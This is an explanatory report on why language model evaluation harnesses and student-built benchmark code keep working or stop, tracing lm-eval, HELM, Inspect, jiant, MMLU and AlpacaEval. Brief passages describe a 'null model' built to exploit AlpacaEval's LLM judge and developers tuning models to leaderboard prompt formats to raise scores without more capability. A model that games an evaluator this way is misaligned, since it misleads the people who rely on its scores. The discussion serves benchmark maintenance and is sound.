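# How long language model evaluation harnesses last, and what their hosts and funders have to do with it

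## What an evaluation harness is and why it needs upkeep

An evaluation harness, or evaluation framework, is software that runs many tests on many language models in the same way and records the scores. Researchers use harnesses to compare models in papers, companies use them to check a model before release, and government institutes use them in safety testing. Three of the best known are the Language Model Evaluation Harness (lm-eval), from the nonprofit research lab EleutherAI; HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM); and Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Students have also written a lot of evaluation code, mostly to accompany a single paper.

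All of this code is free to download, but most of it eventually stops working unless somebody keeps repairing it. A harness's maintainers are the people with authority to review, accept and release changes. Its host institution is the organisation whose name the project carries and which employs or supports the maintainers. Its funding model is the source of the money for upkeep and the terms attached to it. A famous host does not determine how long a harness lasts. For example, under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, in force since 1 June 2026, volunteers still repair serious faults but add no new features. It is hard to judge how much the host and the money matter without knowing what the repairs involve, which depends on how a harness works.

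### One question through a harness

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. One question is how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The correct answer of the four offered is A, that the crisis damaged support for the American model of capitalism.

A harness starts from a task definition, a file that names the dataset and specifies how to turn each row into a question with a known answer. The prompt format sets the exact text the model receives, which might be a line naming the subject, then the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:". Five solved examples usually precede the question. A connection carries this text to the model, which may run on the researcher's own machine or on a company's servers, reached through an API (application programming interface) that lets one program call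 another. The scorer marks each output right or wrong and averages the results over all the questions. The log keeps the prompts, outputs and scores, so that someone can look into an odd result later without paying to run the model again.

lm-eval has all of these parts but leaves the choice of test to the user. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, call it an "orchestration" library, whose job is to run any test on any model reliably. A user can change a prompt by editing one line of a configuration file, and can pass that file to others together with the version number of the library. None of the parts is as clerical as it looks. Even the averaging matters: the official MMLU script averages over individual questions, and averaging over the 57 subjects instead moves the result by several percentage points.

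### Why the same test gives different scores

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A scorer can either compare the probabilities the model gives to the permitted answers, or let the model write its answer and compare the text with the correct one.

The two methods can disagree about a single question. Suppose the correct answer is "A", and after the prompt the model gives a probability of 0.30 to a stray word, 0.25 to "A", and less to "B", "C" and "D". A scorer that compares only the four letters marks the model right, because "A" is the most probable of them. A scorer that checks the generated text marks it wrong, because the model produced the stray word.

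A variant of the probability method scores the whole text of each answer instead of its letter. The scorer adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

score(answer) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(last token)

where each probability is conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Every term is negative or zero, so long answers tend to lose. If answer A has 15 tokens averaging −0.5, its score is −7.5, and an answer D with 10 tokens averaging −0.6 beats it at −6.0. Dividing by length reverses the result. Whether to divide is a choice that somebody has to make, and papers often leave it out.

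In June 2023 these details caused public confusion about the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking that Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, ran on top of lm-eval. Users noticed that the LLaMA models scored much lower there on MMLU than in the paper that had introduced them. Hugging Face staff ran three implementations of the test on the same models and reported the results in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* The original code, by the Berkeley team behind MMLU, compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM required the model to generate the right letter. The January 2023 version of lm-eval compared the probabilities of the full answers. The prompts also differed slightly. lm-eval left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices:".

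| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

LLaMA 65B scores about 15 points lower under lm-eval, and Falcon 40B moves from third place to first. GPT-NeoX's score rises, though it is close to the 0.25 expected from blind guessing. While Hugging Face was still writing up the comparison, volunteers changed lm-eval to match the original method, and the company began rerunning every model.

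A shared implementation lets people who use the same version compare their results, and a correction to it reaches everyone at once. It does not make any of these numbers the true one. Prompt wording alone can make two results incomparable. Biderman and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on the ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and measured 50.1% with one common prompt style and 72.4% with another. The same change lowered GPT-NeoX's score from 38.0% to 26.6%.

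Those are old models, and for recent ones the problem has partly moved to the scaffold, the software that operates a model as an agent. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports tests of an open reasoning model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and sampling settings, a spread that chance could explain. The scaffold mattered far more on agent tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps. Changing it moved GPT-5's score on a programming test by up to 11%, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The case for shared code therefore still holds, but that code now needs to include the scaffold.

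### What breaks when nobody touches the code

A harness can fail without anyone changing a line of it, because most of what it depends on belongs to other people.

Model providers change their APIs, which can make a scoring method unusable. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) relied on the answer letters that models generated because many newer APIs, including Anthropic's for Claude 3, did not return token probabilities. A harness that could score only by probability could not have tested those models. Providers also withdraw models, after which nobody can rerun the old evaluations.

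The datasets that a harness loads sometimes move to new addresses. In version 0.4.9.1 of lm-eval, Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025), in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, corrected the addresses of GLUE, a long-established set of language tests, and of several medical benchmarks. They also repaired the connection to Anthropic's API. Nine months later, in version 0.4.12, Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026) updated more addresses and replaced every reference to CohereForAI, an organisation that had changed its name to CohereLabs. These repairs are small, but without them the affected tests may not run.

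A harness also depends on other software, which is released on its own schedule. EleutherAI dropped support for Python 3.8 when that version reached its end of life. Two packages may also come to require incompatible versions of a third, and then a user cannot install both. In version 0.4.10 of lm-eval, Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues reduced this risk by separating the core from the large packages that run models, so users install only the ones they need. The change also broke any script that assumed the old arrangement.

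New kinds of model require the hardest repairs. Early language models continued a text, but chat models expect special markers around the user's message and the reply. When EleutherAI released version 0.4.1 of lm-eval, support for these chat templates was still planned. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and a scorer may extract part of the working as the answer. Version 0.4.9.1 added a setting that strips the working out. Probability scoring also suits these models badly, because it measures how likely each answer is straight after the prompt, before any reasoning. Until May 2026, lm-eval let users apply probability scoring to reasoning models, which could fail without warning. Version 0.4.12 forbids this.

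Agents also need tools and a sandbox, a sealed environment in which the model can run programs without doing damage. Even a large company can struggle to maintain such environments. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of a programming benchmark's 500 problems because of difficulties with the infrastructure.

### The datasets 4.0.0 release

An episode from July 2025 shows how this happens. Many harnesses fetch their test questions with `datasets`, a Python library from Hugging Face. For years, a dataset's page on Hugging Face's site could include a loading script, a small program that users ran on their own machines to download the raw files and arrange them into rows.

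Loading the data therefore meant running a stranger's code. In a forum thread, *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, Hugging Face's staff explained that they had switched off the site's preview for script-based datasets because some people were abusing it. By June 2024, users of OpenCompass, another evaluation harness, were reporting a warning that the library's next major release would load certain datasets only if the user passed a setting called `trust_remote_code`. Version 4.0.0 then removed both loading scripts and the setting.

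Anyone who installed a harness afresh without capping the version of `datasets` now received 4.0.0, and every test that still relied on a script stopped with an error. GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, was one of them. A user, NelsonGc, reported the failure on the dataset's page in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*. The dataset's maintainer replied that they had no "bandwidth" to fix it and would welcome help. Another user then converted the data to Parquet, a standard table format that needs no script. GAIA's questions come with attachments of many types, and the library could not decode a mixed column automatically, so the volunteer proposed keeping a column of file paths that users could use to fetch the originals.

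The maintainers of lm-eval had begun replacing script-based datasets before the breakage. *Recent Releases of lm-eval*, a release history from Ecosyste.ms, which indexes open-source software, shows that the preceding release replaced two of them, PIQA and BBH, with Parquet versions. On 4 August 2025 Sutawika and colleagues "temporarily" restricted lm-eval to versions of `datasets` below 4.0.0. A restriction like this restores service within minutes, but it creates work later because it shuts out improvements and conflicts with any other package that requires the new version. A user without a maintainer had much the same choice. In *Cannot load Conll2003*, a thread about a dataset for recognising names in text, the advice was to load somebody's converted copy or go back to an older version of the library.

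Arcadia Impact, the London organisation that then managed a large collection of tests for Inspect, reported that changes in dependencies had stopped some evaluations from working and could make others behave differently without anyone noticing. The second problem is more dangerous for research because people can mistake its effect on a score for a fact about the model.

### Frameworks and collections

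The GAIA failure lay in one test, and the rest of the harness was sound. The framework is the general software that connects to models, handles prompts, scores outputs and keeps logs. An evaluation collection is a set of ready-made tests written for a framework. lm-eval and HELM ship the two together, while Inspect keeps them more separate. UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations alongside the framework, and the institute's official list points to packages outside the framework. One of these is Inspect Evals. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* says that it began in 2024 and that a London nonprofit now maintains it.

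The work on a framework grows mainly with the number of model providers and kinds of model it supports, and repairing a connection once fixes it for every test that uses it. The work on a collection grows with the number of tests, because each test brings its own data source, its own scorer and often its own sandbox, and each of these can fail separately. If one test in twenty loses its data source each year, a collection of 10 tests needs such a repair about every two years, and a collection of 200 needs about ten a year.

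Checking a test takes more work than repairing it. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe eight months of running Inspect Evals, which then held over 70 tests. They ran a leading model on part of the data for each test and checked whether the result was within 5% of the published one. Fairly often it wasn't, because the original authors had often not published settings such as the temperature, which controls randomness in the output. To limit the cost, contributors often sampled 10 to 20% of the questions or stopped after spending $100, so they might miss rare faults. Someone had to repeat the manual checks whenever a test changed.

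Version 0.4.12 of lm-eval corrected faults of the kind such checks catch. The RACE test had been omitting the body of the question from the prompt, and another fault corrupted GPQA answers that contained brackets. HELM's maintainers also distinguish the machinery from the tests, and they expect the core to run for a long time while individual tests and models break.

### Telling whether a project is alive

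A project is active while its maintainers add features and publish regular releases. Its active life runs from its public release until they stop. A project is in maintenance mode when its maintainers have announced that they will add nothing new, though they may repair serious faults. A dormant project has gone at least a year without meaningful changes or replies, and without any announcement about its status. A project is archived when its owner formally closes it, on GitHub usually by making the code read-only. Hugging Face evaluated more than 11,000 models for its Open LLM Leaderboard, which it now lists among its archived projects.

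LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, warns that people often mistake stable projects, whose maintainers consider them complete, for inactive ones. A function that checks whether a number is even can go untouched for years and still work. An untouched language model harness is rarely complete in this sense, because so much of what it depends on keeps changing.

Four signs of upkeep are more useful than most. Releases show that somebody still assembles and tests the whole harness, though their contents matter more than their number. Reply times show whether anyone reads bug reports, and some teams set targets for them. Arcadia Impact's target was three days for a first response. Support for current models shows whether the harness can still do its job. The most telling sign, and the slowest to appear, is that the project has survived a change of maintainer. Wes McKinney, who created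 the Python data library pandas, stopped actively working on it after five years, and other developers took over. A project that has never been through this may depend on one person's continued interest.

The figures most visible on a project's page are weaker evidence. A GitHub star is a kind of bookmark, and few people go back to remove one, so the total mostly reflects past attention. Download counts include downloads by automated systems that reinstall the same package many times a day, and by old experiments that use an old version. A recent commit (a saved change to the code) may be a spelling correction or a repair to a project in maintenance mode. HELM still accepts fixes for changed APIs, so its latest commit can be recent even though development has ended.

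Automatic ratings have the same weakness. The Open Source Security Foundation's Scorecard has a "Maintained" check, which covers the last 90 days and gives full marks for about one commit a week. In August 2025 lm-eval earned 10 out of 10, according to Ecosyste.ms, for 30 commits and two instances of issue activity. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard for GitHub Repositories* (2026) objects that such a score is a snapshot with no predictive power. For example, a team can score 10 a month before its grant runs out.

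A different measure looks at how far the work depends on one person. The development distribution score (DDS) is one minus the top committer's share of all commits:

DDS = 1 − (commits by the most active committer ÷ all commits)

If Ana made 150 of a project's 200 commits, Ben 30 and Chloe 20, the project's score is 1 − 150/200 = 0.25. If Ana had made 50 of the 200 and nobody else had made more, the score would be 0.75. A project with a single committer scores 0. Ecosyste.ms publishes a score of 0.452 for a repository with 84 commits by three people, and 0.73 for one with 644 commits by 46 people, where one person still made more than a quarter of the commits.

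The score counts a one-line correction the same as a redesign that took a month, and it leaves out reviewing, answering questions and raising money. It can also hide a handover when computed over a project's whole history. Suppose Ana makes 600 commits and leaves, and Ben then makes 400 alone. The score for the whole history is 0.4, which suggests shared work, but the score for the period since Ana left is 0.

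## 2018 to 2026: what became of evaluation code built by students

Typically, a doctoral student designs a test, writes a program to run it, publishes both with a paper and starts on the next paper. Nobody is then responsible for maintaining the program. If a host institution and steady funding help a harness last, code like this should stop working sooner than lm-eval, HELM or Inspect.

Testing that idea requires a list of projects, and the list can easily be biased. Successful projects are easy to remember because people still use them, and anyone looking for failures will find plenty.

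### Choosing the projects

A fair selection rule ignores what happened to the code after release. The table below includes code if it evaluates language models, researchers have used or cited it widely, and students were among its main authors when it came out. The last condition is the hardest to check, because papers list their authors' universities but seldom show which of them were students.

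Four projects meet these conditions and have a dated public record. Most of the dates and counts come from Ecosyste.ms pages, including *jiant is an NLP toolkit*, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* and *evalplus*.

| Project | Begun | Main authors at release | Last known change | Open issues | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jiant | 2018 | Doctoral students and developers, New York University | October 2021 | 77 (2024) | Ended by public notice |
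| MMLU code | September 2020 | Led by a doctoral student, UC Berkeley | May 2023 | 14 (April 2025) | Dormant, though other harnesses run the test |
| AlpacaEval | May 2023 | Doctoral students, Stanford | August 2025 | 10 (March 2025) | Rankings frozen since December 2024, occasional code changes |
| EvalPlus | 2023 | Doctoral students, University of Illinois | August 2025 | 50 (August 2025) | Active at that date |

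The number of open issues (bug reports and questions that nobody has closed) is a poor guide to whether code is still maintained, because people report problems in software they still use. EvalPlus, which tests the programs that models write, has more than three times as many open issues as the MMLU code, yet its developers were still changing it two years after changes to the MMLU code had stopped.

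The table omits two other candidates. *Robustness Gym* (2021) described a toolkit for finding weaknesses in language models, such as poor results on sentences containing a negation. The toolkit came from Stanford, the software company Salesforce and the University of North Carolina. VentureBeat's *Salesforce researchers release framework to test NLP model robustness* credited it to a senior Salesforce scientist, Nazneen Rajani, and two professors, but the paper's first author was Karan Goel, then a Stanford doctoral student, so it meets the condition on authorship. It is missing from the table because its index entry, Ecosyste.ms' *Robustness Gym*, gives no date for the last change to the code. The other candidate, TruthfulQA, tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. It is missing because students' role in it is unclear.

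The table shows how particular projects stopped, but four projects are too few to estimate a survival rate. It also leaves out SWE-bench, AgentDojo and FastChat, which were led by students. Some of these later found lasting support, so the table probably makes student code look shorter-lived than it is.

### jiant, 2018 to 2021

jiant began at JSALT, a summer research workshop on speech and language technology, in 2018. The NYU Machine Learning for Language Lab then maintained it with help from many outside collaborators. The lab recommended it as the starting point for work on GLUE and SuperGLUE, the collections of language tests that researchers of the time commonly used to compare models.

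jiant worked differently from a present-day harness because few models could then do a task from a prompt alone. A researcher first had to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task, and then test it on examples held back from the training. The introductory example in jiant's documentation fine-tunes RoBERTa, an early language model, on MRPC, a set of sentence pairs, some of which are paraphrases. The program goes through the training pairs three times, 16 at a time, before it reports a score. jiant supported more than 50 tasks, and a researcher could change most of an experiment by editing a configuration file.

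Pruksachatkun, Yeres and colleagues (2020) presented the *jiant* toolkit at a leading conference on computational linguistics. Eight people wrote the paper, including the doctoral students Jason Phang, Alex Wang and Phu Mon Htut, and the lab's head, Samuel Bowman. Phang was the first author listed on the toolkit's next version.

For student code, jiant was well supported. The lab publishes the project's page under the name nyu-mll, and the acknowledgements there list a donation to the university from Eric and Wendy Schmidt, support from the software company Intuit and a graphics card from Nvidia. The Moore-Sloan Data Science Environment, a university data science programme, supported one developer, Jesse Swanson. The acknowledgements mention no money set aside for upkeep after the research ended.

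In October 2020 the team released jiant 2.0, which Analytics India Magazine described as rebuilt from the ground up. It now used Hugging Face's `transformers` library for the models and `datasets` library for the test data. The team moved the old version to a separate repository so that people could still reproduce papers that had used it. On the university's website, Srivastava (2020) wrote that jiant was under active development and asked for contributions. Srivastava also explained that research libraries are hard to build because researchers want to alter the inner workings, so the developers have to expose everything. In an ordinary library, developers can hide the inner workings behind a fixed set of commands and change them freely.

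A year and ten days later, a notice dated 17 October 2021 announced that jiant was no longer actively maintained. There would be no new models, tasks or features, and no updates to keep it compatible with new versions of other libraries. The notice gives no reason and suggests no replacement. Further down, the same page still recommends version 2 for all new projects.

The refusal to keep up with other libraries mattered most to users, because jiant 2.0 depended on two that were changing quickly. Ecosyste.ms' *nyu-mll/jiant issues and pull requests* includes three later reports from users, all still open when the index recorded them. One user pointed out that the list of required packages lacked two that the program needed, another asked about the settings behind the leaderboard results, and in 2024 a third could not install jiant at all.

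The people behind jiant stayed interested in evaluation. Phang, Htut and Bowman co-wrote BBQ, a 2022 test of social bias. Bowman also worked on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and Phang co-wrote the 2024 paper on lm-eval with Biderman and colleagues. A change of method probably better explains why the lab stopped developing jiant. Once large models could attempt a task from a prompt with a few examples, many researchers no longer needed a toolkit built around fine-tuning. To support the new method, the lab would have had to rebuild jiant a second time, a year after the first.

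### The original MMLU code, 2020 to 2023

Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, created the repository for MMLU on 7 September 2020. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) reported in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* that most models of the time scored close to chance. The largest GPT-3 model beat chance by almost 20 percentage points on average.

The repository held little besides a program for running the test through OpenAI's API and a table of results. The questions had to be downloaded from Hendrycks's personal page on a Berkeley department's server. This was enough for the paper and left very little to maintain, but it meant that a test that would become widely used in the field was hosted on a student's web page.

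The last recorded change dates from 28 May 2023, when the best result in the table was 67.5%, from Chinchilla, a 2022 Google DeepMind model. The page invites new results, but a user's question about what to send was still unresolved eight months later. Ecosyste.ms' *hendrycks/test issues and pull requests* lists other open reports, including one of incorrect answers and one of duplicate answers in the validation set, a small set of questions kept apart from the main test.

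By April 2025, the original MMLU code had gone nearly two years without a change or an announcement, so it counts as dormant. The test itself was still widely used. lm-eval, HELM and Inspect each had a version of it, so a researcher who wanted an MMLU score had no reason to use the original code.

That arrangement has two drawbacks. Each harness's developers wrote their own version, which led to the conflicting LLaMA scores of 2023. Errors in the test itself are also hard to correct. A harness's maintainers can repair a prompt or a scorer, but if they change a wrong answer in the test, their scores stop being comparable with everyone else's. Only the test's original authors can issue a correction that the whole field will accept, and by then they had other work. By 2024 Hendrycks was publishing from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Andy Zou, another MMLU author, had joined Phang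 as a co-author of the lm-eval paper.

### AlpacaEval, 2023 to 2025

AlpacaEval tests how well a model follows instructions, such as a request for a recipe or a letter. Such requests have no single right answer, so another model acts as the judge. For each instruction, it compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed reference model and picks the better one. The score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins.

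AlpacaEval was well maintained in its first year, and its maintainers responded faster than those of many projects with paid staff. Ecosyste.ms' *tatsu-lab / alpaca_eval issue stats*, recorded when the project was about a year old, lists 100 issues and 226 proposed changes from dozens of people. On average, the maintainers closed an issue after eight days and dealt with a proposed change in about 16 hours.

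Yann Dubois, a Stanford doctoral student, did much of the work. tatsu-lab's *Releases* attributes to him three of the six changes in version 0.6.2, from April 2024, including both bug fixes. In two of the changes in that version and the one before, outside contributors added their own team's model to the rankings. Such contributions raise the number of contributors without giving the project a second maintainer.

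Releases then slowed. piwheels' *alpaca-eval*, a list of published versions, shows eight in the first four months of 2024 and four in the rest of the year, the last on 27 December. A backlog doesn't explain the slowdown, since RepositoryStats' *tatsu-lab / alpaca_eval* listed 145 closed issues and only 7 open ones earlier that month.

Klu, an AI software vendor, reports in *What is AlpacaEval?* that the rankings have not changed since that December release and contain no frontier models from 2025 or 2026. In August 2025 the code gained an option to use GPT-4.1 as the judge. Its scores are not comparable with the published ones, which came from GPT-4 Turbo, because the two judges have different preferences. If maintainers keep the old judge, its provider may withdraw it, but changing it means running every model in the rankings again.

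The test had also lost some of its value. According to its own documentation, the judge favours long answers and lists. Klu notes that the top entry in the data is a "null model", built to exploit the judge rather than to answer the instructions. Even with money available, someone could reasonably have decided in 2025 not to spend another year on AlpacaEval.

### What reviews of benchmark code found

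Three histories cannot show how common any of this is. Two larger reviews help, although neither separates students' code from other people's.

In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) scored 24 well-known AI benchmarks against 46 good practices. Sixteen were for foundation models, which are general-purpose models such as language models. At least two team members examined each benchmark, giving it 15 points for each practice it followed fully, 10 for each it followed in part, 5 for each its developers only acknowledged, and 0 otherwise.

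Three of the practices concern maintenance: someone has checked within the past year that the code works, users have a maintained channel for feedback, and the benchmark lists a contact person. The average score was 9.6, just below the 10 that Reuel and colleagues consider reasonably good. Foundation model benchmarks averaged 9.1 and the other benchmarks 10.6.

These criteria are lenient. A benchmark with a contact person and a feedback channel, whose developers have not checked the code since release, scores (15 + 15 + 0) ÷ 3 = 10 and passes. The results were worse on criteria with stricter requirements for the code. For 17 of the 24 benchmarks, developers supplied no easy way to reproduce the published results, and for another 4 they supplied only a partial one. Only 3 of the 24 displayed a build status, an automatic sign that the latest version of the code has passed its tests.

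MMLU scored lowest of the 24 benchmarks, with a weighted average of 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still reported results on both when they introduced GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini, without mentioning the difference in quality.

Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, went further and tried to run the code. They collected all the benchmark papers they could find, 31 in total, on three safety topics from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to November 2024: jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads) and hallucination (false statements that sound right). Two doctoral researchers, one senior and one junior, separately followed the instructions for each paper's code on a server with four powerful graphics processors. They gave up on a repository after four hours, and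 the team kept the better of the two results.

| Outcome | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ran as published | 12 |
| Ran after repairs | 9 |
| Did not run within four hours | 3 |
| No public code to run | 7 |

Chu and colleagues report the first row as 39% of all the benchmarks, but it is half of the 24 that came with code. Most repairs fixed mismatched versions of other software or file paths that did not exist on the user's machine. Getting an example to run took specialists about two hours on average. Later benchmarks did no better than earlier ones, though some periods had only two or three papers, too few to rule out a modest improvement.

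The team also compared the benchmarks with 168 repositories from other papers on the same topics. The benchmark authors had made changes about twice as often, on average, and had probably answered questions sooner. But the time since the last change did not differ significantly between the two groups, so there is no sign that benchmark authors maintained their code for longer.

Basic arrangements for upkeep are often missing as well. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) examined thirteen collections of prompts that test whether a model refuses to write malicious code. Only four had an active place to report problems, and none had a published statement naming a maintainer.

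### Why the upkeep stops

The incentives discourage maintenance from the start. Chu and colleagues compared how fast benchmark papers gathered citations with the state of their code. Papers whose code ran gathered citations faster than papers with no public code. Beyond that, neither code quality nor how often the code was maintained correlated significantly with citations, but the standing of a paper's best-known author did. Its rank correlation with citation rate was 0.71, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

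The sample is small, and a correlation cannot show how a paper would have fared if its code had been better maintained. Of the 42 researchers who answered the team's survey, 20 said that better code made them more willing to cite a paper. Still, a student who reads the citation record will conclude that the code should work on the day the paper appears, and that later repairs bring very few citations.

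Students also write their code to suit the paper, so it has to complete one set of experiments on one laboratory's machines. Arcadia Impact found, however, that users of its collection need to run tests in parallel across hundreds of machines or containers, and to swap scorers without editing the source code. Original authors seldom plan for these features and have little reason to add them later.

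Then the student graduates or changes jobs. A company can reassign a departing engineer's duties, but a doctoral student's successor arrives with a new topic and needs a new paper. Graduation is not a stated reason for any of the three projects stopping, so its role is inferred from the timing. jiant is a partial exception because the lab dropped it even though its professor stayed in the field.

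Meanwhile the software the code depends on keeps changing, as it did with `datasets` 4.0.0. Chu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which version 1.0 of OpenAI's Python library could break any benchmark that did not specify an older version. Without a maintainer to release a shared fix, users write their own, and two papers may then report results on the same benchmark using different code.

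Users report such problems on GitHub, where there may be nobody left to answer. AI agents have recently made the problems much easier to diagnose. In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) used issues raised about research code as a record of what stops others from reproducing a paper. They asked agents to find the problems by reading the paper and the code, without running anything. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, found at least one problem resembling a reported one for about 90% of the papers. But a fix reaches every user only if someone with authority over the repository accepts it. Without a maintainer, users can only keep their fixes private or publish forks that others must find and decide to trust.

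At this point a larger harness becomes the easier choice. Abbas and colleagues describe how volunteers add tests to Inspect Evals. The volunteers join for five weeks, in groups of five to ten engineers under one project manager. Each writes a plan for moving a test from its paper into the collection, which the manager and another volunteer review before coding starts. The volunteers then check each other's versions in pairs. The original code often has bugs, so it is an unreliable guide.

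Not every test gets this treatment, because the organisers prefer those with many citations, a well-known laboratory or academic group behind them, and questions that leading models still often get wrong. A popular test will probably find new maintainers this way, but an obscure one whose author has left is unlikely to. Once a test has moved, fewer people use the original code, so its author has even less reason to repair it.

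### Abandoned, finished or absorbed

A repository may therefore have stopped changing because its authors abandoned it while people still needed it, or because they decided that the work was done or that the test had served its purpose. It may also have stopped changing because other people added the test to a harness and no longer used the original code.

Reuel and colleagues treat retirement as a normal last stage in a benchmark's life. In their view, a benchmark is due for retirement when models score close to the maximum, the task no longer matters, or something better exists. The developers should then announce the decision, archive the data and code, mark the benchmark as retired wherever people will look for it, and help users move to an alternative.

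jiant's developers did part of this. Their notice was clear and prominent, and it saved users from waiting for replies, but it named no alternative. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute, managed the end of its own language research library better. The notice for AllenNLP explained that the field was moving quickly and that the institute wanted to work on newer projects. The developers promised to answer questions and fix bugs until 16 December 2022, listed other libraries to use, and invited anyone interested in taking over to come forward. An established institute with paid staff had dropped its library about as readily as a university lab had dropped jiant. The difference lay in how much help the users got.

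The MMLU code is the clearest case of absorption. Its dormancy does users little harm, except that faulty questions remain uncorrected. AlpacaEval is closer to a finished project, since its rankings record how models from 2023 and 2024 compared under one judge, and that record needs no further work.

Maintainers may also still respond to problems after a repository goes quiet, as happened with TruthfulQA. In May 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *TruthfulQA*, its repository had not changed for seven months and had ten open issues. *Gaming TruthfulQA*, a post on the forum LessWrong, later demonstrated a serious flaw in the multiple-choice version of the test. A simple set of rules could pick the right answer 79.6% of the time without seeing the question, because the wrong answers were recognizable on their own. The TruthfulQA team responded with a new multiple-choice format that avoids the problem.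 One commenter offered to help with a full second edition if anybody found the time or funding, and thought the work deserved funding even though improving an existing test was somewhat "unsexy".

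## 2020 to 2026: EleutherAI's harness, from volunteer project to nonprofit upkeep

lm-eval started out much like the student projects that stopped. EleutherAI's volunteers created its repository on 28 August 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, ten days before Dan Hendrycks created the one for MMLU. Nobody employed them to do it, and they had no budget for upkeep. The MMLU code received its last recorded change in May 2023. lm-eval was then in the middle of a complete rewrite, and its maintainers were still publishing releases three years later.

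### Volunteers who needed their own tests

EleutherAI formed in July 2020 on Discord, a chat service. Its members wanted to build an open counterpart to GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI had presented that May, and to compare the two they had to run the same tests. OpenAI had described its methods quite thoroughly, but as Biderman and colleagues point out, it had not released the code, and it had explained how to score multiple-choice questions by probability only in an appendix. The volunteers therefore wrote their own program.

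Leo Gao published the first releases, in 2021 and 2022, and papers usually cite the harness under Gao's name. Many other early contributors appear only under usernames, so the number of students among them is unknown. At least one contributor, Jason Phang, was a doctoral student at New York University. Phang led the second version of jiant, is one of lm-eval's listed authors, and in 2023 wrote the code that connects it to Anthropic's models.

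The harness probably lasted partly because EleutherAI wrote it to test its own models. Hendrycks needed to run one test on a handful of models for one paper, while EleutherAI went on training new models for years and had to test each of them. The people who could repair the harness were therefore also the people who noticed when it broke.

Version 0.2.0 added TruthfulQA and a set of school mathematics problems. Its release notes included a reminder to report each test's version number, because a bug fix could change the scores. Jonathan Tow published version 0.3.0 in late 2022. It replaced the harness's own download programs with Hugging Face's `datasets` library, which left the volunteers with less code to maintain. The change also made lm-eval dependent on `datasets`, whose version 4.0.0 broke many tests in July 2025.

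### The BigScience fork, 2021 to 2023

In November 2021, BigScience copied lm-eval's open code to develop its own version, known as a fork. BigScience was a research workshop in which hundreds of volunteers built a multilingual language model called BLOOM, and its researchers wanted to know how much a score depends on the wording of the prompt. The fork took its prompts from a shared library, PromptSource, and could run one test with several of them. For example, in a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a user could choose a prompt called "does this imply", another called "must be true", or both.

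The fork was not backwards compatible with the original, according to its documentation, so its developers had to adapt EleutherAI's later corrections by hand or do without them. The last change dates from 9 May 2023, though the number of tests is still described on the fork's page as growing. Ecosyste.ms lists 15 open issues and proposed changes, and nobody has archived the repository or posted a notice, so it counts as dormant.

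A lack of resources is an unlikely explanation. BigScience could use Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and the fork's documentation includes a tip for running it there. But the workshop had finished BLOOM in 2022 and had no next model to test.

Stella Biderman and colleagues report that the original lm-eval now also supports PromptSource and the fork's other innovations directly. Biderman and Tow had both taken part in BigScience, which must have made the transfer easier. Most of the work in the fork outlasted it because somebody was still maintaining the original.

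Forks can last when they meet needs that the original doesn't. The documentation for EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) recommends lmms-eval, which began as a fork, to anyone who needs a wide range of tests with images. Stanford CRFM, the host of HELM, also has a fork of lm-eval. Ecosyste.ms' *lm-evaluation-harness* lists it with four stars and no releases, so it looks like a working copy rather than a rival.

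### A nonprofit and a leaderboard

EleutherAI incorporated as a nonprofit research institute in early 2023. Its backers included Hugging Face, Stability AI, the design software company Canva, the cloud provider Lambda and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. It could now hire volunteers as employees, and it had a legal identity that did not depend on who was active on Discord.

The same year, Hugging Face built its Open LLM Leaderboard on lm-eval. This gave anyone who released an open model a reason to care how the harness scored it. Biderman and colleagues describe developers who trained their models to match the exact format of the leaderboard's tests, down to the separators that a particular version of lm-eval placed between parts of the prompt. This could raise a model's score without making it more capable.

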